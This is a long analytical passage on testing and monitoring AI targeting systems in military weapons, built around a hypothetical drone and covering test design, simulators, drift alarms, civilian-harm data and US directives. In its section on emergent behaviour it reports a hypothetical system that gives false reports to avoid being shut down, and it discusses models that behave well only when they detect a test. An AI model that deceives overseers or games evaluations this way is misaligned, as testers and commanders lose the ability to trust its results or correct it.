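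Components that pass their own tests can still fail when they are combined. If a drone's image-recognition network needs half a second to process a frame and the drone flies at 20 metres a second, the drone has moved ten metres by the time the label appears. In a column of closely spaced vehicles, the software might attach the label "tank" to the lorry behind. Testing the network on still images would not reveal this fault.

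### Choosing which conditions to combine

The Department of Defense lists dozens of factors that could affect an autonomous system, including sun angle, wind, vegetation, snow, wildlife, bystanders, enemy action and the behaviour of friendly units. It estimates that the possible combinations could easily number in the billions to trillions. Twenty factors with four settings each give 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations, which would take about 35 years to simulate at 1,000 flights a second.

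Experimental design means choosing combinations of test conditions so that a small number of runs gives as much information as possible. One common approach, a pairwise design, includes every pair of settings at least once. It relies on the assumption that most failures require only one or two adverse conditions.

Suppose the testers choose seven factors for the drone and give each an easy and a hard setting. Testing every combination would take 2^7, or 128, runs. These six runs cover every pair:

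| Run | Terrain | Weather | Camera | Satellite navigation | Decoys | Civilian vehicles | Operator link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Field | Clear | Intact | Working | None | None | Working |
| 2 | Woodland | Fog | Damaged | Jammed | None | None | Working |
| 3 | Woodland | Fog | Intact | Working | Present | None | Lost |
| 4 | Field | Clear | Damaged | Jammed | Present | Nearby | Working |
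| 5 | Field | Fog | Intact | Jammed | None | Nearby | Lost |
| 6 | Woodland | Clear | Damaged | Working | Present | Nearby | Lost |

Run 3 has both fog and decoys, run 2 has only fog, run 4 has only decoys and run 1 has neither. Any other two columns also contain all four combinations, so six runs cover all 84 pairings (21 pairs of factors with four pairings each). A tester who started from easy conditions and changed one factor at a time would need eight runs and would never test two hard conditions together.

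The six runs include only 193 of the 280 possible combinations of three settings. For example, fog, a damaged camera and nearby civilian vehicles never occur in the same run, though they occur together in 16 of the 128 full combinations. If fog and a scratched lens together blur a bus enough for the model to classify it as a tank, the drone could pass all six runs and still have that fault. A design with 12 runs can cover every combination of three settings, but it would miss at least a quarter of the combinations of four.

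Each of the six runs can take many flights, because it needs enough vehicles to support a statistical claim, which can mean hundreds, as the earlier calculations showed. If the drone does badly in run 6, testers have to change its five hard conditions one at a time to find the cause. The design also treats "fog" as a single setting, although visibility of 200 metres is a very different problem from visibility of two kilometres. It can't cover a factor that nobody listed, such as smoke from burning stubble. Testers should therefore add the combinations that would do the most harm, which in this case would include fog, a damaged camera and buses together.

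### Simulation, hardware tests and live trials

Tests that cover many conditions rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most realistic tests are slow and expensive. The Department of Defense recommends alternating between the two. For a drone, testers begin with large batches of simulated flights and use the results to rule out conditions in which it is almost certain to succeed or fail, since they would learn little from testing those again. They run live trials in the remaining conditions. If the live results match the simulation, they add components or widen the conditions and begin again. If the results differ, the most likely cause is a flaw in the simulation, which they fix before rerunning the batch.

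Several kinds of test combine parts of a simulation with parts of a live trial. Engineers can run the software on the drone's own processor while a simulator feeds it pictures at normal speed, to check whether it makes decisions in time. They can connect operators at simulated consoles to see how people respond. They can also fly the real drone over an empty field while a computer inserts artificial vehicles into its video, to test its response to a "bus full of civilians" without endangering anyone. The department calls such mixtures live, virtual and constructive testing. Live elements are real people and equipment, virtual ones are real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive ones are simulated people and equipment.

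Testing on a stand-in aircraft first can reduce the risk further. The department describes a progression in which the same software flies a cheap small drone, then an experimental fighter jet called the X-62A, and finally the intended aircraft. A stand-in may have a different camera or vibrate differently, though, so its results mostly apply to the decision software. The last developmental trials take place on a closed range, before operational testing.

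### How testers validate a simulator

An error in a simulator can affect every result testers draw from it. Department of Defense policy requires each simulation used for decisions to be verified, validated, and accredited for a specific purpose. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and validation checks that it matches the real world well enough. The specific purpose matters because a simulator might predict how a drone flies in wind but render fog poorly, so testers could use it to study crashes but not visual recognition.

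To validate the simulator, testers fly the real drone, record the weather, the vehicles and the flight path, and reproduce the same flights in the simulation. Suppose recall over ten real hazy flights averages 88 per cent and ranges from 76 to 96 per cent. The simulator also gives an average of 88 per cent, but its results range only from 86 to 90. It has failed to reproduce the flights with the lowest recall, which a stress test is meant to find. The department therefore wants testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average.

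If the simulator overstates recall by one percentage point when visibility is five kilometres, by four points at three kilometres and by nine at two, its error is growing as the fog thickens. Testers shouldn't trust its prediction for one kilometre.

Testers can compare a simulator with reality only in conditions they have flown, but they need it most for conditions that are too rare, dangerous or expensive to fly. No statistical method fully removes this problem, but testers can reduce it by using the simulator to predict the results of a few difficult flights before flying them. A simulator that predicts those results correctly deserves more trust than one that engineers adjusted afterwards to fit them.

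The department prefers simulators that the government owns, because they are separate from the developer's goals, and it wants them to run the drone's actual software where practical. Suppliers may refuse to hand over that software, so the contract has to secure access. Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, at which 100,000 one-hour flights would take one computer more than 11 years, or 100 computers about six weeks.

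### Finding the failure boundary

The drone has to reach 90 per cent recall. Suppose that in simulation it reaches 95 per cent when visibility is four kilometres, 94 at three, 91 at two and 58 at one. Recall drops below the threshold somewhere between one and two kilometres, so testers next try 1.5 and keep halving the interval that contains the drop. Four rounds locate it to within about 60 metres, while evenly spaced tests would need 15 further conditions for the same precision. The Department of Defense recommends software that automates such searches by concentrating tests where results change quickly.

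Halving the interval works if performance declines steadily, but a trained model can also fail in an isolated pocket of conditions well inside the boundary, perhaps when a low sun makes hay bales cast tank-shaped shadows. Testers can look for such pockets by varying light, terrain and sensor noise at random within realistic ranges. If a pocket makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, 3,000 random scenarios have about a 95 per cent chance of including it. They will miss most pockets that are a hundred times rarer.

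The boundary can also move when another condition changes. For example, it might be 1.8 kilometres with a clean lens and 2.6 kilometres with a scratched one. The envelope then has to include both limits or apply the stricter one to every flight. A single limit is simpler for a crew in a hurry.

Testers also need to know what the drone does after something fails. They cut the operator link, supply invalid data or overload the processor, and check that the system fails in a controlled way, which the department calls failure path testing. *Measuring Robustness*, a companion to the British training card on reliability, suggests that a system facing unexpected inputs could switch to a predefined safe mode or refer the problem to an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't reach an operator, so testers have to check the safe mode with the link cut. The card also warns that a system's ability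 to adapt should not make its behaviour unpredictable.

### Red teams and run-time limits

An enemy will look for weaknesses in a system that random scenarios may never expose. A red team is a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail, adjusting its approach as it learns how the system behaves. It can find such a weakness in days. The Department of Defense recommends repeated adversarial tests with varied simulated threats, and wants testers to check each layer of the system's defences.

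A red team's results don't give an error rate, because the team chooses attempts that are likely to succeed. If it makes the drone fail in 12 of 40 attempts, that doesn't mean the drone will fail 30 per cent of the time in battle. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time, access or imagination. The team also works from assumptions about the enemy, and the department acknowledges that adversaries conceal their plans and tactics and deliberately mislead American observers.

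Designers can add run-time limits, which restrict what the system may do during a mission, to reduce the harm from weaknesses that testers miss. Earlier examples included a monitor that switches to a simpler model when an input looks unfamiliar. Other limits might stop the drone from leaving a marked area, or from nominating vehicles when measured visibility falls below the minimum in its envelope. If testers have validated the monitor, the department would accept weaker evidence about the rest of the system, because approval then depends on keeping the system within set risk tolerances.

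Relaxing the evidence requirements for a system because a monitor enforces its limits is reasonable when a simple program can check those limits. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software will order a turn whenever a drone's reported position reaches the boundary of its area. The proof assumes that the reported position is right, so the drone may still cross the boundary if satellite navigation fails. A rule against nominating buses as targets is much harder to enforce, because the monitor would have to recognise a bus, probably with another trained model. Relaxing the requirements for the whole drone because its boundary check is reliable would leave its ability to tell buses from tanks untested.

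### Narrowing the envelope or fixing the system

Once testers know that recall falls below 90 per cent when visibility drops to 1.8 kilometres with a clean lens, or 2.6 with a scratched one, the programme might require three kilometres' visibility for every flight. That leaves a margin for errors in estimating visibility. The restriction requires little engineering work but could ground the drone for much of a foggy winter. If that is unacceptable, engineers have to improve the system.

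The right way to fix a failure depends on its cause. The Department of Defense recommends building instruments into the software to record what the system perceived and how it reached its decision. These records can help distinguish a coding error from a lack of training data or a faulty sensor. Retraining the model on foggy images would be a waste if the failure was caused by moisture inside the lens.

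After a repair, testers repeat the conditions the drone passed as well as those it failed, because a model retrained on fog may perform worse in sunshine. Automation makes this practical in simulation. Testers also need some foggy scenarios that the developers have never seen. Otherwise the developers can train the model on the test scenarios, and a higher score may show only that it has learned those scenes.

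Narrowing the envelope also depends on units staying within it in war. The department gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was designed for static targets such as buildings. Crews who needed to hit moving vehicles found ways to do so with the same bomb, but a human crew judged each attack. If a brigade sends the drone into fog because it has nothing else, the crew may not notice that the model has stopped finding tanks.

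The department describes a similar dilemma without resolving it. Commanders urgently want a system for an operation, and using it immediately might save lives, but it has not been tested in some of the expected conditions and has already behaved in unintended ways several times. Task-based certification partly resolves the dilemma, but not if the unintended behaviour occurred in conditions where the system had passed its tests.

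Official policy has been slow to adopt this cycle of testing and repair. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit for the US Congress, found that Pentagon-wide policies largely left out repeated testing and digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system) for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. The planning documents of selected programmes had the same gaps. GAO focused on policies because guidance is generally not binding, which is also true of the 2025 guidebook. The Pentagon announced further changes to acquisition in November 2025, too late for GAO to assess.

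### Whether tests can capture emergent behaviour

Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even rigorous testing can't make autonomous weapons predictable. They were responding to a draft text from UN talks that they think puts too much confidence in testing and human control. Testers can measure only what they know to look for, but a system in a complex environment may develop emergent behaviour, which its designers never anticipated. For this reason, Colijn and Podar would regulate the classification algorithm rather than the outcomes of the weapon system.

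They add that a system may satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose. In one of their scenarios, developers reward a weapon for reducing the sound of gunfire, and it attacks building sites and firework displays because they are also loud. In another, a surveillance system identifies enemy positions accurately during tests but reports false ones in the field, because it would otherwise risk being shut down for poor performance. If systems may behave well only under supervision, good test results might reveal very little about how they would behave in a war.

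Colijn and Podar support these claims with invented scenarios and earlier research, not with experiments on weapons. Their gunfire example is a weaker argument against stress testing than it looks, since a competent red team would probably try other loud noises. But their more basic point, that testing is always incomplete, doesn't depend on the scenarios. The Department of Defense itself accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible and that many of the most serious failures are very rare.

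The numbers support the objection for very rare failures. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the failure rate needed for safety-critical tasks at around one failure per 100 million hours of operation, and considers this unattainable with current AI components. Testing alone couldn't demonstrate such a rate either, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight by 1,000 drones. Tests can therefore support modest claims about reliability, like those in the earlier calculations, but not extreme ones.

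Supporters of testing can reply that an army doesn't need to predict everything a system might do, as long as it has good evidence about the conditions in which it will use the system and reliable limits that keep the system within them. Richard and colleagues' review of testing practices supports this kind of reply, since it accepts that test results may justify claims about a bounded mission. The reply is more convincing for some models than for others.

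The case for testing before fielding is strongest for a small image detector whose weights stay fixed after testing. The model that testers examined is then the one that is fielded, and it can produce only boxes, labels and scores. If it processes each picture separately, it has no memory of earlier ones and can't use them to detect that it is being tested. It may still do better on a test range because the vehicles there are clean and stand in the open, but testers can correct for that by using dirty vehicles and footage from the front. The detector may still fail on inputs that weren't tested, and limiting the conditions in which it is used reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

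The objection is more serious for software that learns a strategy by trial and reward, especially if it controls a swarm. Such software can exploit a badly chosen reward, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the size of the swarm. Ten drones form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more. Testers may never see the sequence of moves that leads a swarm to attack the wrong place. Commanders can limit the damage by restricting the swarm's area, flying time and number of munitions, even when nobody can predict its behaviour, but an attack inside the permitted area could still be unlawful or inaccurate.

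If a model keeps learning in the field, its earlier test results can lose all their value. The Department of Defense describes such results as only a snapshot of performance. It gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, even those it could cross safely. No test of the original version would show this behaviour. Preventing the model from learning during missions restores much of the value of testing, but the model then can't adapt to new enemy tactics.

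The worry about systems that act differently under test applies most to large general-purpose models that plan and use software tools. They read text and can work over many steps, so the wording of a scenario or the lack of routine messages might reveal that the scenario is an exercise. Repeating the same kind of test doesn't help, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, 30,000 clean runs are no more reassuring than 300. Testers can make exercises harder to recognise by using recorded message traffic, or they can insert unannounced test cases into ordinary work and look for differences in behaviour. A clean result would still be weaker evidence than it is for an image detector, because testers can't be sure they have removed every clue.

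Limits on use offer less protection when a model only advises. A programme can deny the model access to weapons and restrict the databases it may search, but a commander can still accept a mistaken recommendation and order a strike.

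## Monitoring fielded systems and deciding when to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model, used in a particular way, against the enemy and in the environment that the tests represented. All of these can change once a military fields the system. Monitoring means checking whether the system still performs as well as it did in its tests, and it can show when to test the system again.

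Suppose the drone that searches farmland for armoured vehicles passed its tests under a limit that allows 2 per cent of its nominations to be wrong.

### The monitoring loop

Monitoring depends on records. For each nomination, the drone should store the image, label, confidence score, model version and flying conditions. The operator's console should keep recording what testers recorded before fielding, including how long each decision took. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, Kwik (2025) suggests that design standards could require military AI to log every input and output, much as airliners carry flight recorders.

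The United States may not be recording whether it used AI in individual airstrikes, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without those records, nobody can compare the error rate of strikes that used AI with that of strikes that did not.

Analysts next establish what each nominated object was, using evidence other than the model's output, and compare the error rate with the limit. If the rate is too high, the commander can restrict the drone to certain conditions, send the model back for retraining, or withdraw it. A restriction can take effect the same day, but it works only if somebody knows which conditions cause the errors. After retraining, the tests and the error count start again.

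Analysts can monitor some warning signs without ground truth. If the drone usually makes 19 nominations a day and suddenly makes 40, either more tanks have arrived or the model has started flagging something else. Analysts can also track the brightness of the images, the average confidence score and the share of nominations that operators reject. Changes in these measures can reveal that something is different, but analysts can't tell from them alone whether the drone is making more mistakes. The measures can also stay steady while performance collapses, as the confidence scores did in the Air Force trial of target-recognition software.

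### Finding out what has changed

A model's performance can drift even if nobody alters the model.

| What changes | Example | What the records might show | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Engineers retrain it on winter images | New labels for old stored images | Repeat the acceptance tests |
| Enemy | Crews put out a new kind of decoy | More errors near enemy positions | Test the drone against the decoy |
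| Environment | Snow falls | More errors across the whole region | Ground the drone until it passes tests in snow |
| Use | Operators handle 40 nominations an hour, not 20 | Faster approvals and fewer rejections | Restore the tested pace |

Stored images help analysts tell these causes apart. If an updated model makes mistakes on old images that the previous version labelled correctly, the update caused them. If an unchanged model still does well on the old images but badly on this week's, the enemy or the environment has probably changed. If the model does equally well on both sets but more wrong nominations reach the artillery, the analysts should look at how operators are using it.

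A change in the number of targets can look like a fault in the model. With 20 tanks among 1,000 objects, a drone that just meets the limit makes 19 correct nominations and about 0.4 wrong ones. If half the tanks leave, the correct nominations fall to 9.5 but the wrong ones stay at about 0.4. The share of nominations that are wrong doubles to 4 per cent, although the detector is as good as before, so retraining would not help.

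### Setting an alarm

If 2 per cent of nominations are wrong, 200 reviewed cases should contain about 4 errors. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 1.98

An alarm at 10 errors is therefore about three standard deviations above the expected number. A drone that still meets its limit will set it off in about 0.75 per cent of batches. But if the true error rate rises to 5 per cent, the expected number of errors is 10, and each batch has only a 55 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of at least one alarm is 79 per cent over two batches and 91 per cent over three.

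| Alarm level in 200 cases | Chance of a false alarm at 2% wrong | Chance of catching a rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 errors | 11% | 88% |
| 8 errors | 5% | 79% |
| 10 errors | 0.75% | 55% |
| 12 errors | 0.08% | 30% |

A false alarm may ground a useful drone for a few days, but missing a rise in errors can lead to wrong strikes. An army could use two levels, reviewing more cases after 8 errors and restricting the drone after 10. It would also need to allow for how many checks it makes, since more checks produce more false alarms. With the alarm set at 10 errors, an army that checks 50 units every two weeks would get about ten false alarms a year even if every drone met its limit.

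Larger batches make changes easier to detect but take longer to collect. With 500 cases, an alarm set at 20 errors is again about three standard deviations above the expected number, and it catches a rise in the error rate to 5 per cent about 87 per cent of the time. A single drone making 19 nominations a day would take nearly four weeks to produce that many. Analysts can combine results from several drones that carry the same model if the drones fly in similar conditions.

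Small rises are much harder to detect. If the error rate goes from 2 to 3 per cent, a batch of 200 cases has only an 8 per cent chance of triggering the alarm, and ten batches have a 57 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. If analysts instead count the errors across all 2,000 cases and set the alarm at 50, they have about a 92 per cent chance of catching the rise. Both methods have about a 7 per cent chance of a false alarm over the ten batches, so a running total is better for detecting slow drift.

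Analysts have reviewed only the drone's nominations, so none of this reveals the tanks it missed. To check recall, they have to label a random sample of everything it filmed. If 2 per cent of objects are tanks, they would have to examine about 2,950 objects to find the 59 tanks needed to show a recall of 95 per cent.

### Why ground truth is scarce after a strike

After an attack, the explosion may have destroyed the evidence, and the enemy may control the area. A drone that dives into its target sends no video after impact. Kwik, drawing on a study by Hathaway and Khan, reports that American forces put too few resources into collecting data after attacks, and that the data are often incomplete and slow to arrive. Assessments mostly cover military results, such as whether the target needs another strike, and rarely cover harm to civilians. The Rainforest Journalism Fund cites a 2020 study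 which found that most civilian casualty incidents since the attacks of 11 September 2001 have not been investigated.

Estimates of civilian harm can differ widely. *US Forces in Somalia*, a tally by Airwars, a British group that monitors airstrikes, puts civilian deaths from American operations in Somalia at between 91 and 167, while US forces confirm 5. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which can also be wrong, but an error rate based on even its lowest estimate would be about 18 times as high as one based on the official number.

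The thoroughness of official reviews also seems to vary. According to Airwars, the United States has acknowledged only 3 per cent of the lowest estimates of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, but more than a third of the alleged casualties in the battle of Mosul in Iraq. An apparent fall in errors from one campaign to the next may therefore only mean that officials investigated or accepted fewer claims.

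Selective review can make a failing system appear to pass. Suppose the drone makes 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. Burning tanks are easy to recognise from the air, so analysts confirm 570 of the 950 correct nominations. A wrecked lorry is harder to identify, so they confirm only 10 of the 50 errors. Their records show 10 errors in 580 resolved cases, or 1.7 per cent. This is below the 2 per cent limit, even though the true error rate is 5 per cent.

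Survivorship bias has a similar effect when records are lost with the drones. If 80 of 100 flights return with an error rate of 2 per cent, and the 20 lost flights had a rate of 10 per cent because of jamming and smoke, the true rate is 3.6 per cent, assuming each flight made the same number of nominations. Analysts who see only the surviving records will report 2 per cent.

Analysts can reduce both biases by choosing a random sample of nominations before anyone knows the outcome, sending the data to base during the flight where possible, and counting unresolved cases separately. If they find 3 errors in 200 cases but can't resolve 40 of the others, the error rate could be anywhere from 1.5 to 21.5 per cent. That range is too wide to show whether the drone meets its limit.

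### Combat use as evidence

Combat exposes a system to real camouflage and jamming and to exhausted operators, which no test range can fully reproduce, so Ukraine's millions of annotated frames of combat footage are valuable. Developers can, for example, train a model on footage from before June and test it on footage from June, July and August to see how quickly its performance declines. They could use the results to estimate how often the model needs retraining.

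Footage labelled by people can't show how many vehicles both the model and the annotators missed. If annotators overlook a tank hidden under a net, the model's failure to detect it isn't counted. Such uncounted misses may help explain the gap between the Ukrainian ministry's 70 per cent and the lower estimate that the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk gave Military Times. Ukrainian data also mostly show Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain, so they are weaker evidence about other wars.

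American combat data are harder to use because so much is secret. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) reports that the Pentagon introduced Project Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, but that the number of strikes they assisted remains classified. He analyses Somalia and finds no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm, which increased according to the investigation's headline. This is evidence against assuming that AI makes strikes safer, but comparing the periods before and after Maven arrived can't by itself show that the software caused an increase, because the number of strikes, the rules and the targets may also have changed.

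One of Shabibi's cases shows why testing detection accuracy is not enough. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon has not released the results of a second review. A test of vehicle detection would count this case as a success regardless of who was in the vehicle, because it only measures whether the model detects vehicles correctly.

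In another case, Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq. The strikes reportedly killed up to three civilians, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. These official disclosures aren't enough to calculate an error rate, which requires the numbers of correct and incorrect identifications.

Learning from strikes also harms people. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the drone would make an average of about 18 wrong nominations before the alarm, set at 10 errors in a batch, went off. If operators approved half of them, nine attacks would hit the wrong object. On a test range, the same 18 errors would harm nobody. Armies can also learn from flights in which nobody fires, by recording what the model would have nominated and checking the objects later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that policymakers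 may seek out conflicts in which to test their systems.

### What investigations say about AI and the Minab school strike

The Pentagon's investigation into the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was still unpublished in mid-October. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from unnamed officials who took part in it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), they describe a build-up of smaller errors rather than one catastrophic decision. Along with records of other potential targets, Maven received one that still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day of the war.

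The officials also said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If these accounts are right, AI-enabled software processed a false record and people trusted it too much. They don't establish that a model misidentified the building or, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, that an AI system independently decided to attack it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It faulted the United States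 for not doing everything feasible to verify the target, a finding about the state's conduct rather than the software.

An alarm that counts a model's errors would probably have missed the problem, because analysts who checked Maven's recommendation against the same database would have marked the school as a correct target. An intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A retest trigger for target records could have helped. For example, the software could withhold any site that has imagery more than a year old or an unresolved analyst's note until somebody checks it again.

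People could also have made that check. American doctrine includes an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command carried one out. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts.

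Palantir has since added a function that re-examines intelligence for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but those catches don't show how many it misses. Testers could insert 100 records they know are outdated and count how many the function flags. They should also retest the operators, because those who already expected Maven to warn them may now check even less themselves.

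The lessons have been slow to become public. The investigation began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the Pentagon planned to delay releasing the report until after the elections, while members of Congress sought to require disclosure.

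### Iterative Assessment

Kwik's framework, Iterative Assessment, is meant for failures that careful testers could not have predicted. In one of his hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the model misreads a traditional clothing pattern seen from a certain angle. The tests had included typical local clothing, but not this combination of pattern and angle. In another, a chatbot that helps officers analyse targets infers from their hurried wording that they want speed more than accuracy. A human rights report later reveals that many of the targets the officers approved were civilian.

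In these cases, users learn of flaws that were there from the start. Kwik calls this change in knowledge an "epistemic transformation". The software and environment stay the same, so most rules for repeating a review would not apply, because they require a change in the system or its use. Retest triggers therefore also have to cover new evidence about an unchanged system.

Iterative Review, the first of the framework's two mechanisms, treats a system's legal approval as provisional. Reviewers keep collecting data after fielding, without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learn something new. They might ban the drones from regions where the clothing is common, and Kwik thinks revoking the chatbot's approval would be reasonable. He expects such institutional decisions to take longer than the month in which the harm occurs.

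The second mechanism, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, lets units act sooner. Units monitor the effects of their attacks, including harm to civilians, and share what they find with each other and with their superiors. Commanders then have to respond. They might stop using the drones, fly them only where surveillance has found no local civilians, or use them only for defence in places without civilians. Kwik considers it unreasonable for them to check only for distinctive clothing, because commanders would know from the reports that the drones were hitting local people, but not why. Until someone finds the cause, commanders should act on the broadest plausible explanation.

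Sharing reports makes a rise in errors much easier to detect. Suppose ten platoons each review 50 nominations in a month, and the error rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent. A typical platoon sees three errors instead of one. At the old rate, three or more errors would occur by chance in about 8 per cent of months, so its commander may reasonably dismiss them as bad luck. Together, the platoons see about 30 errors instead of the expected 10, a difference of more than six standard deviations.

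Kwik presents the framework as best practice rather than existing law. He accepts that it needs staff, surveillance aircraft and communications that armies may want for other work, and that it can't prevent the first accident. It also assumes that commanders act in good faith. The framework doesn't set a number of errors at which they must act, which is sensible for rare and serious failures. If a drone attacks a family and the log shows that it labelled their tractor as a tank, the commander shouldn't wait for more errors before acting. A numerical threshold is better suited to common mistakes that seem harmless individually.

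### When a model update is substantial

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Kwik quotes it, requires a new senior review of a variant when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The clause covers many changes outside the software but gives no way to measure whether a difference is substantial. It also omits operators who work faster or have less training than those in the tests.

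Comparing the behaviour of the old and new models is a better way to judge an update than counting altered weights, because many small changes may have little effect while a few may matter a great deal. Suppose the two models each mislabel 100 of 2,000 stored images, so both score 95 per cent. If they share only 40 of those mistakes, the update has corrected 60 errors and introduced 60 others. An army might accept new errors on hay bales but require complete retesting if 30 of the new errors were buses labelled as tanks.

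Software companies commonly rerun a fixed set of tests after every change, release a new version to a few users first, and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. They may also run the new version in the background. On the drone, the operator would see only the old model's nominations while the computer recorded the new model's. If the two disagreed about 40 of 2,000 objects, analysts could start by finding out what those 40 actually were. This saves much work, but it can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

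Medical regulation offers a way to decide in advance which updates need a new review. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan describing future changes, their expected effects and how the maker will test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. The European Union's AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, takes a similar approach to high-risk AI. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose.

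A plan for the drone could allow engineers to retrain the model on new images of the same vehicles, provided it still met its limits on fixed tests and on recent footage that the engineers had not seen. Adding a new type of target, a new camera or a new region would require a full set of trials. But an enemy can change tactics unpredictably, so military plans would need revision more often than most medical ones.

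Small losses can also add up over several updates. If a rule requires retesting only when an update lowers recall by more than one percentage point, ten updates that each lower it by half a point could take recall from 95 to 90 per cent without triggering a test. Testers should therefore compare each update with the last version that passed the full trials, not only with the version it replaces.

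Urgent updates are the hardest to regulate. If an enemy introduces a decoy that fools the drone in one attack out of three, waiting a month for tests may do more harm than fielding a repair that engineers have checked only briefly. The army could stop using the drone wherever the decoy has appeared, or it could approve the repair for two weeks and require a second sensor to confirm every target. The temporary approval should expire on a fixed date, so that units don't keep using the emergency version because nobody has found time to test it.

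## Who approves and tests AI weapons in the United States

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons specifies which officials must approve a weapon before it enters development and again before fielding, what testing it needs, and who can waive the review. It doesn't set a performance threshold for any of these steps.

The hypothetical farmland drone is outside the directive while it is unarmed. If the Army gives it a warhead and an operator selects each vehicle, the drone counts as semi-autonomous and needs testing but not senior review. If it can also select a vehicle on its own after jamming has cut the link, it needs both testing and senior review.

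### Approval before development

Under the Department of Defense directive, three people must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a copy of the directive in an online archive of AI policy, lists seven things for them to verify. One is that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends and, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator for further instructions. If the drone's limit were 20 minutes, the reviewers would check what it does after that. A drone that has lost its link can't ask an operator, so it would have to stop.

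The officials also check that the programme plans to test the weapon "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". An unintended engagement is an attack on something the commander or operator didn't mean to hit. The wording sensibly ties the amount of evidence to the harm a mistake could do, so a drone that flies near villages should need more evidence than one that attacks radars in an empty desert. But it doesn't specify how much more. A programme could defend 299 faultless trials as sufficient, or ten times as many, and the reviewers would have no written figure to compare with either number.

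### Testing and the decision to field

The testing rules apply whichever acquisition route a programme takes. The service must test the drone under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and look for emergent behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, the tests must also confirm that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the programme's own requirements in effect become the pass mark. If the required recall in fog is 80 per cent, a drone that reaches 81 per cent passes this part of the test, although the senior reviewers could still reject it.

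The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks this work from outside the programme. It approves operational test plans for the largest programmes and others on its oversight list, evaluates whether those weapons have met the required standards, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. A separate Pentagon manual covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems.

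Before fielding, the three officials work through a second list of requirements, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. They verify that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement with the weapon, that lawyers have completed their review, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also verify that somebody is ready to monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way units use the weapon.

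The officials must verify that tests assessed the weapon's reliability and effectiveness under realistic conditions, but not that the results exceeded any stated level. Other clauses require "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as expected, and the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Someone must still decide what rate of wrong strikes is acceptable, such as one in 50 or one in 5,000, before anyone can fail a drone on those grounds.

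The rules for later changes are based on the concept of an operating state, which is the system's status at a given moment, such as searching, attacking or returning to base. A state transition matrix records the possible moves between states. If an update lets the drone attack after losing its link, where it previously had to return to base, the matrix changes and the operational test office can order new tests of the whole system. Retraining the neural network on images of snow doesn't change the states or transitions, but it may change what the drone attacks. The directive also requires appropriate testing of any change, including retraining, but the stated purpose of that testing is to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". A fall in recall from 95 to 88 per cent might not count as degrading a critical safety feature.

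| Step | Who decides | Standard in the directive | What someone still has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
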